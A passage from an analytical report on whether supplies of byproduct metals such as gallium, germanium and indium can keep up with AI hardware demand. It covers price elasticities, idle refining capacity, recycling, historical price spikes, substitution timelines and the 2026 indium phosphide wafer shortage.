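| Indium | Fu | 0.10 | No figure |
| Selenium | Fu | 0.03 | No figure |
| Eight metals, including copper and silver | Vertier and colleagues | 0.52 after one year | 0.67 after five years |

The USGS estimates imply that doubling the price of gallium would raise its output by 32% in the first year and 46% in the long run. For germanium, the increases are 61% and 135%. The gallium estimates have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.28, so the true response could be close to zero.

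The USGS economists also found that gallium output more than doubled after 2010 for reasons other than price. At the long-run elasticity, the price would have had to rise about fourfold to have the same effect. Germanium output depended on production of its host metal, zinc, as well as on its own price. It grew by about 2.2% in the long run for each 1% rise in zinc production.

The indium and selenium figures come from Fu's conference abstract, *Identification and econometric assessment of high-criticality byproduct metals for clean energy applications*. Fu thought that limited zinc production was holding back indium output. Fu, Polli and Olivetti (2019) later analysed 40 pairs of host and byproduct metals in *High‐Resolution Insight into Materials Criticality*. They argued instead that refiners had too little incentive to improve indium recovery, and that zinc production was probably not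 the limit. This fits Frenzel's finding that refiners could at least double indium output.

All of these elasticities are much higher than the 0.005 calculated earlier for a metal whose refiners already recover everything they can, so refiners must usually have had metal left to recover in the decades covered by the data. But an average over decades doesn't show how much they have left now, and the scope for recovering more indium has shrunk since 2014. Within a single year the response is weak, with estimated elasticities below 1 for all 74 mineral commodities studied in *Understanding market sensitivity* (Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues, 2025).

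Some modellers assume that higher prices do not raise byproduct output at all. In *Gallium: Assessing the Long-Term Future Extraction, Supply, Recycling, and Price*, a study using the WORLD7 simulation model, the gallium price affects demand but has no significant effect on supply. The USGS estimates suggest that this is too pessimistic over several years, although it may be roughly right over a few months.

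### Evidence from individual mines

Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, used data from 318 mines in 43 countries between 2000 and 2019. They separated price changes caused by higher demand for a particular mineral from those caused by economic growth or supply problems, and followed each mine's output for five years. A 10% price rise caused by higher demand for the mineral raised output by about 5% after one year, whereas output fell at first in Jordan's older sample of mines.

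Most of the effect came from copper, nickel and silver. As the theory of byproducts predicts, mines' output of secondary metals responded significantly to the main product's price but not to the secondary metals' own prices, and output of the main product did not respond to the prices of the secondary metals.

The data cover cobalt, lead, molybdenum, platinum-group metals and zinc as well as the three metals above, but not gallium, germanium or indium, which are used in AI hardware. They also cover only mine production, so they can't show whether refineries extract a byproduct or discard it, a choice that matters most for the byproducts in AI hardware.

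### What a correlation with the host can show

Bigerna and Campbell (2025), in *The impact of by-product production on the availability of critical metals*, looked for signs that host production was holding back the output of base-metal byproducts. Byproduct output was strongly correlated with host output (0.787 to 0.962), while byproduct and host prices were less correlated (0.093 to 0.750). They see this as a possible sign of constrained production, because the byproduct's output follows the host's while its price moves more independently.

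That reading is plausible, but we would also expect a high correlation if refiners wasted most of the metal. Suppose zinc ore contains 50 grams of indium per tonne and refiners always extract 10 grams. As ore production rises from 10 to 13 million tonnes, indium output rises from 100 to 130 tonnes. The correlation is exactly 1, yet refiners could produce five times as much indium from the same ore. Two outputs that both grow for decades will also correlate strongly even if neither limits the other.

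The amount of byproduct recovered per tonne of host metal is more informative than the weak price correlations, because two metals with different uses can have unrelated prices anyway. For indium, this amount rose a great deal, so refiners can't have been at a ceiling all along. For germanium, it fell even though the ore contained more than refiners recovered. Host production did not set a fixed limit in either case.

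### Poor production data

Even the output figures are uncertain. *Challenges and Opportunities in Hydrometallurgical Recovery of Germanium from Coal By-Products* reports world production of refined germanium as 140 tonnes in 2021. The USGS study cites industry data that put China's output alone at 156 tonnes that year.

Trade figures are no more reliable, because China's customs codes combine many gallium products with other materials. The USGS economists estimated that China exported 185 tonnes of gallium in 2022, but they inferred about a third of that from how much other countries must have received to support their own production. To guess which shipments of compounds contained germanium, they excluded those worth less than $300 a kilogram.

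Information about the ore is even scarcer, because mining companies rarely report resources of metals that hardly affect whether a deposit is worth developing (Huston and Bastrakov, 2024, *Germanium, indium, gallium and cadmium in zinc ores*). In *Why price signals fail for by-products*, Rousseau, Cathelineau and colleagues (2026) tried to derive each metal's elasticity from its share of production and revenue at host operations. They had to add a mathematical constraint to get a stable answer because real price and production data were too imperfect, so elasticities estimated from such data are rough guides.

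### Idle plants and new ones

Refiners can raise output fastest where equipment already exists. For about 2022, the USGS listed primary gallium plants with a combined capacity of 1,189 tonnes a year, but they produced only 638 tonnes. These plants could therefore have supplied all of the growth to about 900 tonnes in 2025. Nearly all of them were in China, which had 1,056 tonnes of the capacity.

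Plants elsewhere could make 124 tonnes a year but made 10. The rest of the world used about 169 tonnes, so even at full output these plants would have met less than three-quarters of that. Germany had 40 tonnes of idle capacity, Kazakhstan 25, Ukraine 15 and Hungary 8. The USGS assumed in its main scenario that plants in countries with no current production would need six months to restart. If they couldn't restart at all, the spare capacity available within a year would fall from 77.5 to 41 tonnes.

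Nominal capacity may overstate how much producers can actually supply. Plants outside China have a nominal capacity of 80 tonnes of germanium a year, but 20 tonnes of that is in Finland, which has produced none since about 2016. China expanded its germanium capacity from 230 to 307 tonnes a year between 2019 and 2021, so its refiners can add a substantial amount within two years.

Indium is the most recent example. CCTV Finance (2026), part of China's state broadcaster, visited a refiner in Lufeng, Yunnan province, that extracts indium from smelter waste. In March 2026 the company expanded its plant to a design capacity of 500 tonnes a year, about 45% of world output in 2025. It also built a line that can purify 100 tonnes a year to 99.99999%, the grade that makers of indium phosphide need, and began trial production in November.

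This expansion may add less metal than it seems to. The plant needs indium-bearing waste, some of which may previously have gone to other refiners. The purification line produces no new indium because it only cleans metal already extracted. China's capacity for high-purity indium was close to 1,000 tonnes a year by the end of September, according to an incomplete industry count.

Many of the projects announced outside China since its export controls began are at a much earlier stage. Langford (2026), in the mining publication Skillings, reports that in laboratory tests NeoTerra extracted 85% of the gallium from samples of the Monte Muambe deposit in Mozambique. The deposit's estimated resource of 11.73 million tonnes of rock contains about 480 tonnes of gallium, so at that recovery rate the entire resource would yield less than half of one year's world output.

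At Grass Patch in Western Australia, Mount Ridley Mines recovered 56% of the gallium with a new leaching process, where ordinary hydrochloric acid had recovered none. The ore contains only about 29 grams of gallium per tonne. At 56% recovery, a mine that dug 5 million tonnes of ore a year would produce about 80 tonnes of gallium, and it would also have to sell rare earths and scandium to spread its costs. The company has not yet shown that its process works at full scale, and buyers would still have to test the metal before using it.

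Chinese refiners can add equipment within a couple of years, sometimes within months, while new producers elsewhere still have to prove their processes, raise money and find customers. For an AI company with an order due next year, the number of existing plants matters more than the total amount of unrecovered metal.

### Recycling

Factories that use gallium and indium waste much of what they buy, and recycling that waste reduces the amount of new metal they need. If a fraction y of the metal ends up in the finished product and recyclers recover a fraction r of the rest, the new metal needed for each unit of metal in the product is

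new metal = [1 − r × (1 − y)] / y

If 40% of the metal a factory uses ends up in its products and nobody recycles the rest, the factory needs 2.5 kilograms of new metal for each kilogram in its products. If recyclers recover 80% of the waste, it needs 1.3 kilograms.

Much of this recycling already happens. The USGS estimated that in about 2022, 155 tonnes of gallium were refined from factory scrap worldwide, compared with 325 tonnes of high-purity metal from new gallium. Outside China, scrap supplied 105 of the 230 tonnes of refined metal. Recycling plants outside China could have handled another 88 tonnes if they had found more scrap. Recycling can't make up for a cut-off in supply for long, because the scrap comes from metal that factories bought earlier.

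Recyclers recover very little of these metals from discarded products, under 1% for germanium, because the metal is spread too thinly. To collect one tonne of indium, they would have to strip the coating from about 1.25 million square metres of screen, and at the 2025 price the indium would be worth only about $370,000. Old AI hardware would not help much either. If AI's use of a metal grows 1.79-fold a year and equipment lasts three years, recovering every gram from scrapped equipment would supply only about 17% of the metal that new equipment needs.

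### The measurement that would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by measuring the recovery rate at the main refineries before and after a large price rise. For each refinery, they would need the tonnage of host material it treats, the byproduct content of that material, the amount it extracts, and the cost of extracting more. Frenzel's method estimates the content from deposit types, and the elasticity studies use world output totals, so neither provides these figures.

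There are few enough plants to make such a survey possible. The industry data that the USGS used listed ten germanium operations in China, and five of them, in Yunnan, held nearly half of the country's germanium capacity. Refiners treat the figures a survey would collect as commercial secrets, so a government would probably have to require their disclosure, or a large buyer would have to ask for it in a contract.

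Indium is a current test of how far output responds to price, because its price has roughly doubled in a year, according to the chairman of the refining company that CCTV Finance interviewed. With Fu's elasticity of 0.10, a doubling would add only about 80 tonnes to the 1,100 tonnes produced in 2025. If refiners add several hundred tonnes while zinc production stays flat, they had plenty of room to recover more. If output hardly rises, a high recovery rate would mean that indium output is near its ceiling, and a low one would mean that the world is short of extraction plants.

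## Past price spikes and how long substitution took

When refiners cannot quickly produce more metal, a shortage lasts until buyers find a way to use less. Past price spikes in byproducts and other metals are the best evidence of how long that takes.

### Whether byproduct prices are more volatile

*Volatility of by-product metal and mineral prices* (Redlinger and Eggert, 2016) uses regression analysis to compare byproducts with metals mined as main products. Byproducts' yearly average prices over the previous 50 years were about 50% more volatile on average, the same figure that Bellois and Ryan give. If a main metal's price typically moved by 20% in a year, a byproduct's would have moved by 30%. There were exceptions, and monthly prices for the latest ten years gave only mixed evidence of a difference.

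Eggert suggests a reason for the mixed result in *How true is conventional wisdom about price volatility of tech metals?* (2016). So little byproduct metal is traded each month that published prices often stay the same for several months, which can make a volatile market look calm. Eggert also lists possible causes of the higher yearly volatility, including dependence on the host metal, the small number of mines and buyers, and the lack of public information. The study did not establish which matters most.

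Indium's average yearly price change, in percentage terms, was larger than tin's from 1990 to 2010, almost entirely because of 1995 and 2004. *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (USGS, 2013) lists yearly prices for indium and for tin, which companies mine mostly as a main product. Indium's price changed by an average of 39% a year and tin's by 17%. In the median year, indium's price changed by 14% and tin's by 12%. Without 1995 and 2004, indium's average change would be 18%.

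Byproduct markets may themselves cause some of this instability. *Jointly produced metal markets are endogenously unstable* (2020), by Kihyung Kim, uses game theory to model a company that sells a main product and a byproduct and competes with two other firms. It finds that instability can arise within the market as well as from outside shocks such as strikes. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* suggests that supply disturbances may also move cobalt's price more because it is a byproduct, which would make the price a poorer guide to demand.

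### Spikes in six metals

Cobalt averaged $5.62 a pound in 1977 and $32.83 in 1979, and peaked above $40. Part of the increase comes from the data switching from a producers' contract price to a free-market price. Demand was also growing quickly, the US government had stopped selling cobalt from its stockpile in 1976, and the producer in Zaire, now Congo (Kinshasa), had run down its stocks and was rationing its customers. The 1978 invasion of Zaire's copper and cobalt region is the best-remembered cause, but the country produced more cobalt that year than the year before.

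Buyers recycled more cobalt, used less of it and switched to other materials where they could, while producers added capacity. A recession then reduced demand, and by 1983 the average price had fallen back to $5.76. Magnet makers made the most lasting change. Many replaced cobalt alloys with ferrite, a cheap ceramic based on iron oxide. In the early 1980s General Motors and Sumitomo Special Metals separately developed the neodymium-iron-boron magnet, which needs little or no cobalt but made its users dependent on rare earths.

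Tantalum has had two of the sharpest spikes even though it is mostly a main product or co-product. In the late 1970s processors expected a shortage and bid against each other for ore. The price rose from about $25 per pound of tantalum oxide at the end of 1977 to about $118 in mid-1980. Electronics companies redesigned circuits to use aluminium components instead of tantalum ones. By 1982 the price had fallen below its 1977 level. The industry may have held 5,000 tonnes of tantalum oxide by then, more than 12 years of production at that year's rate.

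In 2000, as mobile phone sales boomed, capacitor makers feared another shortage and ordered two or three times as much tantalum as they needed. The extra orders looked like real consumption, which made a shortage seem more likely, and the price rose from $34 to $220 in a year. When the electronics market turned down, the shortage did not appear, and the price fell to $37 by the end of 2001. AI companies that order more chips or lasers than they need could cause a similar price spike.

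Palladium is mostly a byproduct. Tom Butcher, writing for the MMTA, a minor metals trade association, reports that in 2008 the South African and Zimbabwean mines that produced palladium earned the most revenue from platinum, and the main Russian mine earned the most from nickel. Carmakers were already using more palladium in catalytic converters to meet stricter exhaust limits when Russian shipments ran late and the price rose from an average of $363 an ounce in 1999 to $1,083 in early 2001.

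Carmakers went back to platinum in converters for petrol engines, and the palladium price was down to $326 by the end of 2001. They could switch quickly because they had used platinum before. Makers of electronic components and dental alloys also replaced palladium, and Butcher notes that nickel can take its place in ceramic capacitors. Ford, which had bought a large stock of palladium at high prices, wrote off about $1 billion in January 2002. The switch to platinum also raised demand for rhodium, another byproduct. Carmakers returned to palladium once it was much cheaper than platinum again.

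Indium is the best test of whether a byproduct metal's high price reduces output of the products that use it. Its average price rose from $110 a kilogram in 2002 to $946 in 2005. Demand for flat screens was growing quickly just as a French indium plant and several Chinese zinc mines closed. Screens still became cheaper, and people bought more of them. Even at the 2005 price, the indium in a square metre of screen coating cost only about 75 cents.

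Screen makers had no ready alternative to indium tin oxide, so they relied on recycling. By 2007 the world produced more indium from recycled material, mostly factory scrap in Japan and other countries that make screens, than from ore. The price fell slowly and in 2010 was still five times its 2002 level.

Ruthenium is the closest parallel to AI hardware, because demand came from a new generation of computer equipment. Disk makers had begun to use perpendicular magnetic recording, which fits more data on each disk by standing the magnetised regions upright. According to the platinum group association's *Computer hard disks*, the new technology increased the amount of ruthenium in a disk.

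Ruthenium cost $87 an ounce in January 2006. Most of the rise came between 1 November 2006 and the end of January 2007, when the price went from about $210 to $780, according to USGS's *Platinum-Group Metals in January 2007* (2007). It reached a record $870 in February. US imports rose from 23 tonnes in 2005 to 36 tonnes in 2006, and then to 44 tonnes in the first 11 months of 2007. Their value rose almost twelvefold, from $50 million in 2005 to $596 million in those 11 months. The 2007 quantity is more than mines now produce in a year, so it probably includes recycled metal that entered the country more than once.

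Disk production kept growing. If a full year's mine output of ruthenium, about 30 tonnes, had gone into the roughly 500 million drives shipped in 2007, each drive would have held 0.06 grams of new ruthenium, worth about $1.70 at the record price.

The price of ruthenium began to fall in March 2007, dropping from $850 to $675 within the month (USGS, *Platinum-Group Metals in March 2007*, 2007). By July it had fallen as low as $375. Disk makers found ways to use less ruthenium per drive, and in early 2009, during the financial crisis, the price was back to $89.

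But using less ruthenium did not end the industry's dependence on it. The price more than quadrupled in 2017, to $190, partly because of demand from disk makers (van der Walt, 2017, *Rush for Ruthenium Has Metal Soaring 375 Percent in 2017*). It reached $800 in 2021 (Mining Weekly, *Ultra-rare metal rides AI boom as commodities star performer*) and about $1,750 in March 2026 (Engineering News, *Ruthenium prices hit record high as AI boom squeezes supply*).

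Hafnium's average price rose nearly eightfold between 2021 and 2023. Makers of superalloys for jet engines were buying more as air travel recovered from the pandemic, while hafnium output still depended on demand for reactor-grade zirconium. In 2025 the metal still cost nearly five times as much as in 2021. The computing power of AI chips sold grew faster in 2023 than it has since, so the spike did not visibly hold them back.

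The table measures how long each spike lasted. Prices are yearly averages for cobalt, indium and hafnium.

| Spike | Mostly a byproduct? | Price before and at the peak | Months to the peak | Time for the price to halve | Back to the old price | What eased it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, 1977–79 | Yes | $5.62 to $32.83 a pound | About 24 | About 2 years | 1983 | Substitution, recycling, new capacity, recession |
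| Tantalum, 1977–80 | No | $25 to $118 a pound of oxide | About 30 | Under 18 months | 1982 | Aluminium components, large stocks |
| Palladium, 1999–2001 | Yes | $363 to $1,083 an ounce | About 18 | Under 12 months | End of 2001 | Return to platinum |
| Tantalum, 2000 | No | $34 to $220 a pound of oxide | 12 or fewer | 12 months or less | Nearly, end of 2001 | Fall in orders |
| Indium, 2002–05 | Yes | $110 to $946 a kilogram | About 36 | More than 5 years | Not by 2025 | Recycling |
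| Ruthenium, 2006–07 | Yes | $87 to $870 an ounce | 13 | 5 months | Early 2009 | Less metal per drive |
| Hafnium, 2021–23 | Yes | $781 to $6,130 a kilogram | About 24 | Not by 2025 | Not by 2025 | No clear response |

The price fell fastest where buyers could return to an older material, thin a layer or cancel orders they had never needed. It fell slowest for indium and hafnium, whose main users could do none of these things. The histories of these spikes contain no sign that the output of cars, screens, disks or chips fell because the metal was too expensive, but this is weak evidence because they follow prices and contain little about factories. Buyers in every case could also still get metal if they paid enough, which might not be possible during an export ban.

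### The problem of remembering only famous spikes

Famous price spikes are a biased sample of price rises. People call a rise a spike because the price later fell, while a price that rises and stays high soon seems normal. A fairer sample would include every large rise in a group of metals.

The USGS price tables make it possible to track prices after a spike for seven byproducts: cobalt, hafnium, indium, iridium, osmium, palladium and tellurium. Between 1970 and 2005, there were 15 cases in which the price of one of these metals at least doubled from one year to the next. Five years later, the price was lower than in the year of the doubling in nine cases and higher in six. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so some of the later prices look higher than they were in real terms.

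Tellurium accounts for three of the six cases in which the price stayed up. Its price rose about thirtyfold, from $3.18 a pound in 2002 to $100 in 2010, although USGS changed its price source during that period. Chinese electronics companies and makers of cadmium telluride solar cells were buying more, and speculators who expected a shortage also bought some. AI could keep a metal's price high in the same way, because its demand would keep growing after the first price rise.

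The sample also leaves out products that companies never designed because a metal cost too much. Nobody records those products, so evidence from past spikes probably underestimates the harm from high metal prices.

### Why chipmakers change materials slowly

*Modeling byproduct and coproduct mine production and mineral substitution* (2025) points out that many byproducts are used where their properties are hard to replace, which limits how quickly buyers can respond to prices. To replace a material, a chipmaker usually has to develop a substitute, qualify it and change the production line.

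The replacement of silicon dioxide with hafnium oxide in transistors is a well-dated example of substitution. By the early 2000s the silicon dioxide layer in the fastest transistors was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five atoms. Intel researchers had been looking for a replacement since the 1990s. In November 2003 the company announced that it had built fast transistors with a new insulator and planned to put them into production in 2007. It released the first processors that used them four years later, in November 2007. TSMC, which now makes most AI processors, began volume production of its first chips with a similar insulator in 2011.

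Switching to hafnium oxide also forced Intel to change the transistor's gate, which was then made of polysilicon, a form of silicon. Combining the two materials slowed the current and made it hard to set the voltage at which the transistor switches. Intel therefore replaced the polysilicon with metal. Chips contain two kinds of transistor that need different voltages, so Intel had to find a suitable metal for each and fit both into the production process.

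Qualification takes time even when nothing goes wrong. A standard reliability test from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, takes 77 chips from each of three production lots and runs them at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. None of the 231 chips may fail. If 1% of all the chips were faulty, the chance that the whole sample would pass is

0.99²³¹ ≈ 0.10

A pass therefore gives 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of chips would fail under those conditions. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory before anyone can test it, so one round of production and testing takes four to five months. If a chip fails, the manufacturer must find the cause and start another round. After the manufacturer finishes testing, large customers run their own tests.

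Makers of flash memory, the chips in solid-state drives, are now replacing some tungsten wiring with molybdenum, which conducts better in very narrow lines. Factories deposit tungsten from a gas, but the usual molybdenum compounds are solids that have to be heated into vapour, so chipmakers need different equipment. Lam Research, an American maker of chip machinery, introduced a molybdenum deposition machine in February 2025, and Micron was an early user. There is no clear public date for the start of this work, so the example shows the steps involved better than how long they take.

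Chipmakers made both changes to get better chips, not because of a metal shortage, and their choices sometimes made them more dependent on byproducts. Hafnium and much of the world's molybdenum are byproducts, unlike silicon and most tungsten.

An urgent shortage might speed up the work, and a company can usually approve a new supplier of the same material much faster than a new material. But if AI's use of a metal grows 1.79-fold a year, in line with its power use, it grows about tenfold in four years. If chipmakers start work on a replacement when AI uses 1% of the metal's supply, AI will need about 10% of today's supply by the time the replacement is ready. If they wait until AI uses 10%, AI will need all of today's supply by then.

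### Replacing gallium nitride in power supplies

Data centres could probably replace gallium nitride sooner, because companies already mass-produce the alternatives. The transistors in a power converter switch on and off many thousands of times a second. They lose energy in two main ways:

power lost = I²R + E × f

Here I is the current, R is the transistor's resistance when it is on, E is the energy lost in each switching cycle and f is the number of cycles per second. Gallium nitride and silicon carbide can block a given voltage with a much thinner layer than silicon can, which reduces both R and E.

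| Material | Where it works best in power conversion | Byproduct metal | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium nitride | About 100 to 650 volts | Gallium | Dependence on gallium |
| Silicon carbide | About 650 volts and above | None | High cost, little advantage at low voltage |
| Silicon | All voltages, especially low ones | None | Higher losses or larger equipment |

Silicon carbide could replace gallium nitride in the high-voltage stages with almost no loss of efficiency, but silicon would waste more energy. Power supplies with only silicon transistors can meet the Titanium grade of the 80 PLUS scheme, which requires 96% efficiency at half load. The best designs with gallium nitride or silicon carbide reach about 98%.

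To deliver 100 megawatts to its servers, a data centre with 98% efficient power supplies draws 102.0 megawatts. With 96% efficient supplies it draws 104.2 megawatts, about 2% more, and the supplies give off twice as much heat. If silicon also lowered efficiency by two percentage points in a later, low-voltage stage, the data centre would draw a little over 4% more power in total.

For an AI company that is short of electricity, a 4% penalty means about 4% less computing power. AI's power use roughly doubles each year, so this loss equals about three weeks of growth. Space may be a larger problem, because silicon power supplies that match gallium nitride's efficiency switch more slowly and need larger coils and capacitors, which would take up more room in already crowded racks. Manufacturers would also have to redesign and retest their power supplies, which would probably take a year or more.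 If gallium supplies stopped suddenly, they would need stocks to cover that time.

### Using less of each metal

Using less of a metal, known as thrifting, is often faster than substitution because the manufacturer keeps the material it knows. A recent example is the tiny tungsten carbide and cobalt drills that make holes in circuit boards, for which AI has greatly increased demand. A manager at Jinzhou, a drill maker in Shenzhen, told CCTV Finance that a drill which once needed 4 to 5 grams of tungsten now needs only 0.1 gram. At their peak, raw material prices had risen three- to fourfold.

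Even if tungsten costs four times as much, the tungsten in each drill now costs less than a tenth of what it did. Jinzhou makes nearly 110 million drills a month, up from about 70 million in 2025. That many drills would need about 5,900 tonnes of tungsten a year at 4.5 grams each, or 7% of world output, but only about 130 tonnes at 0.1 gram each. These figures come from one company, which did not say how long the change took or whether it covers every drill it makes.

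In the late 1990s, after a price spike, screen makers adopted a coating process that needed only a third as much indium per screen. That reduced demand for a while, but screen sales grew so much that a larger spike followed in 2005.

A one-time cut in the amount of metal per unit delays the growth of AI's total use by

t = ln(1 / (1 − c)) / ln(g)

Here c is the fraction by which manufacturers cut the metal in each unit, and g is the factor by which AI's use of the metal would otherwise grow each year. The table uses g = 1.79.

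| Example | Cut per unit | Years of growth it would offset |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rare earths in some magnets if the price doubled (US Department of Energy estimate) | 43% | 1.0 |
| Indium in screen coatings, late 1990s | 67% | 1.9 |
| Tungsten in circuit-board drills | 98% | 6.5 |

A cut as large as the one in drills is possible only where a product starts with much more metal than it needs. The ruthenium layers in hard disks and the hafnium oxide in transistors are already only nanometres thick, so manufacturers can save metal there mainly by wasting less of it during production.

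## Whether the 2026 indium phosphide shortage is a shortage of indium

The 2026 shortage of indium phosphide comes mainly from the difficulty of turning indium, a byproduct metal, into crystals, wafers and lasers. Companies that make lasers for data centres could not buy as many wafers as they wanted, but filling every order would have taken only a few per cent of the world's indium. The price of indium in China still rose by about 60% in less than six months that year.

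### Why AI clusters need indium phosphide lasers

Chips in a training cluster exchange data over parallel channels called lanes. Hardware makers are moving from lanes that carry 100 gigabits per second to lanes that carry 200 or 400. At these speeds copper links work over shorter distances and need more power, so builders are starting to use optical fibre inside racks as well as between them.

Glass fibre absorbs the least light at a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres and distorts pulses the least at about 1,310, so lasers for longer links work at these wavelengths. A laser's wavelength depends on the band gap of its light-emitting layer, which is the energy an electron releases when it gives off light:

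wavelength in nanometres ≈ 1,240 / band gap in electronvolts

The two wavelengths need band gaps of about 0.80 and 0.95 electronvolts, which alloys of indium with elements such as gallium, arsenic and phosphorus can provide. A thin layer of alloy grows without defects only on a crystal with nearly the same atomic spacing. Indium phosphide matches these alloys well, while silicon and gallium arsenide do not.

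### From smelter residue to laser

Smelters recover crude indium that is 95% to 99% pure. Refiners purify it to 99.99% or 99.999%, and then to the 99.9999% that wafer makers need.

The wafer maker heats the pure indium with phosphorus to form indium phosphide, melts it and grows it into a single crystal. In one common method, the melt sits above a small seed crystal and cools slowly from the bottom, so that the atoms line up with the seed as they solidify. Phosphorus escapes from the melt unless the furnace holds it at about 27 times atmospheric pressure. The crystal is brittle, and uneven cooling shifts rows of atoms out of place, which can ruin a laser made from it.

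A wire saw cuts the crystal into wafers, which the manufacturer grinds and polishes. The laser maker then grows the light-emitting layers on top, etches them, adds metal contacts, cuts the wafer into chips and tests each one.

Different companies lead at each step. The table combines figures from *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) and *China's Indium Phosphide Surge* (Global Semi Research, 2026).

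| Step | Leading producers |
|---|---|
| Crude and refined indium | China, 70% to 80% of refined output |
| Purification to 99.9999% | Dowa and JX of Japan, using mostly Chinese indium |
| Wafers | Sumitomo Electric of Japan (about 42%), AXT of the United States (36%), JX (13%) |
| High-end laser chips | Lumentum and Coherent, both American (over 80% together) |

China makes more than 70% of the world's primary indium but only about 10% of finished indium phosphide wafers, according to *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026). The 10% probably leaves out AXT, which makes all its wafers in Beijing. If it does and AXT's share is 36%, plants in China make nearly half of the world's wafers. AXT's exports need Chinese licences even when the customer is American.

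### How large the shortage is

A widely repeated estimate puts 2026 demand at 2.6 to 3.0 million wafers and supply at about 750,000, a gap of more than 70%. *Three minor metals forced "out of stock" by AI computing* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, attributes the figures to the consultancies Omdia and Yole Group. Zhou and a 2026 report on China's indium phosphide wafer industry by Guanyan, a company that sells market research, attribute the 2026 forecast to Yole alone. Both count 2025 demand, about 2 million wafers, in 2-inch equivalents, so the 2026 forecast almost certainly uses the same unit. A 6-inch wafer counts as nine 2-inch equivalents because it has nine times the area of a 2-inch wafer.

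The 70% gap is probably an overestimate. *A seismic shift in the supply chain*, published by Yole's analysts in *Compound Semiconductor* in December, puts nominal capacity at about twice demand. After subtracting wafers that fail inspection, wafers that await export approval and output already reserved under long contracts, the analysts find that the remainder falls short of this year's demand. They expect manufacturers to need two to three years to catch up. If demand were 2.6 million wafers or more, nominal capacity would exceed 5 million, and a 70% gap would mean that only about one-seventh of that capacity was usable.

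Yole's sales forecasts support the same conclusion. Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*, from October, puts wafer sales in 2031 at $1.25 billion, and the December article puts them at $1.09 billion. At about $4,000 for a 6-inch wafer, that is 270,000 to 310,000 wafers, or 2.5 to 2.8 million 2-inch equivalents. Yole expects sales to grow by 74% to 80% a year until then, so demand is unlikely to have reached that level in 2026. The comparison is rough, because Yole may count only wafers for AI, and if prices fall, the same sales would represent more wafers.

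Global Semi Research thinks that buyers worried about export controls have also ordered more than they use to build up stock, as capacitor makers did with tantalum in 2000. It found demand estimates ranging from 600,000 to 1.5 million wafers, and many of these estimates counted wafers of different sizes together. Guanyan's figures also conflict with each other, putting usable capacity in 2025 at 600,000 to 700,000 wafers but shipments at about 911,000.

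Indium phosphide is nevertheless in short supply. Semiconductor Today's *AXT's revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports that AXT is rationing all its customers. Laser factories are also short of capacity. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) estimates that demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded what it could make by about 30% in 2025. In July 2026 Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the gap between supply and demand was already wider for indium phosphide than for memory chips.

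But the shortage has not visibly slowed AI hardware. Live in the Future's *$700 Billion in AI Spending Depends on a Metal* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that shipments of the fastest optical modules would grow 2.6-fold in 2026, to 63 million. If usable wafer capacity grew by only 7% to 25%, as the 70% estimate implies, manufacturers would need to use far less wafer per module or have large stocks to meet that forecast.

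Estimates of the price rise differ as much as estimates of the gap. iFeng and Guanyan report that a 6-inch wafer rose from $1,400 in early 2025 to $5,000 in April 2026, but neither names a source. Yole reports a rise of about 70% between 2024 and 2026, from an implied $2,350 or so to roughly $4,000. An analyst at Sinolink Securities told CCTV Finance that wafer prices had risen 90% to 100% since the start of 2026. The estimates differ less on the current price, $4,000 to $5,000, than on the starting price, perhaps because they cover different grades or contracts.

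### How much indium the wafers need

The indium in a wafer is

indium = area × thickness × density × indium's share of the weight

Indium phosphide weighs 4.81 grams per cubic centimetre, and indium makes up 79% of that. The thicknesses in the table are typical ones.

| Wafer | Thickness | Indium in one wafer | Indium in 3 million wafers | Share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-inch | 0.35 mm | 2.7 g | 8 tonnes | 0.7% |
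| 4-inch | 0.625 mm | 19 g | 56 tonnes | 5% |
| 6-inch | 0.675 mm | 45 g | 135 tonnes | 12% |

The demand forecast is in 2-inch equivalents, so 8 tonnes of indium is the best starting point. Larger wafers are thicker, so the same area cut entirely from 6-inch crystals would contain about 15 tonnes. The 135-tonne figure can't be right, because 3 million 6-inch wafers at $4,000 each would cost $12 billion, about ten times the sales that Yole expects in 2031.

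Manufacturers need to buy more indium than the wafers contain because they discard the ends of each crystal and any part with too many defects, and sawing turns some of the rest into dust. Guanyan puts the overall yield of imported wafers below 50%. If only a quarter of the purchased indium ends up in wafers that pass inspection, manufacturers must buy 32 tonnes to make wafers containing 8 tonnes, and 60 tonnes to make wafers containing 15. If recyclers recover 80% of the waste, manufacturers need only about 13 and 24 tonnes of new metal. Meeting the whole forecast would therefore take 1% to 6% of the 1,100 tonnes that refiners produced in 2025.

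Refiners could probably supply that much. By Crangle's estimates, they had capacity for 1,700 tonnes in 2025, of which about 600 tonnes was idle, including roughly 255 outside China. Some plants with idle capacity may lack indium-bearing residues to treat, but a tenth of that capacity would cover the highest estimate. Purification does not appear to be a bottleneck either, since the Chinese industry count put high-purity capacity at close to 1,000 tonnes a year.

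Indium also makes up too little of a wafer's cost to explain why wafers are expensive. At the Chinese price in early December, about 4,500 yuan or $670 a kilogram, a $4,000 wafer contains about $30 worth of indium. A manufacturer that loses three-quarters of its indium and recycles none buys $120 worth per wafer. Indium averaged $351 a kilogram in the United States in 2024, so the increase since then has added at most about $60 to the cost of a wafer, while the wafer's price has risen by about $1,650.

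AXT's results are consistent with this. Its indium phosphide revenue rose from $13.1 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $54.3 million a year later. Higher prices and a shift to larger wafers account for part of the increase, but AXT also produced a much larger total area of wafers. Its joint venture JinMei now refines high-purity indium, and AXT's managers say demand is growing faster than they can add capacity.

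### Why indium became more expensive anyway

Indium traded at around $225 a kilogram for most of the period after 2018, according to Argus' *Price volatility may rise in fragmented indium market*. The price in China rose from 2,960 yuan a kilogram at the start of 2026 to 4,720 in mid-June, then fell to about 4,500 by December.

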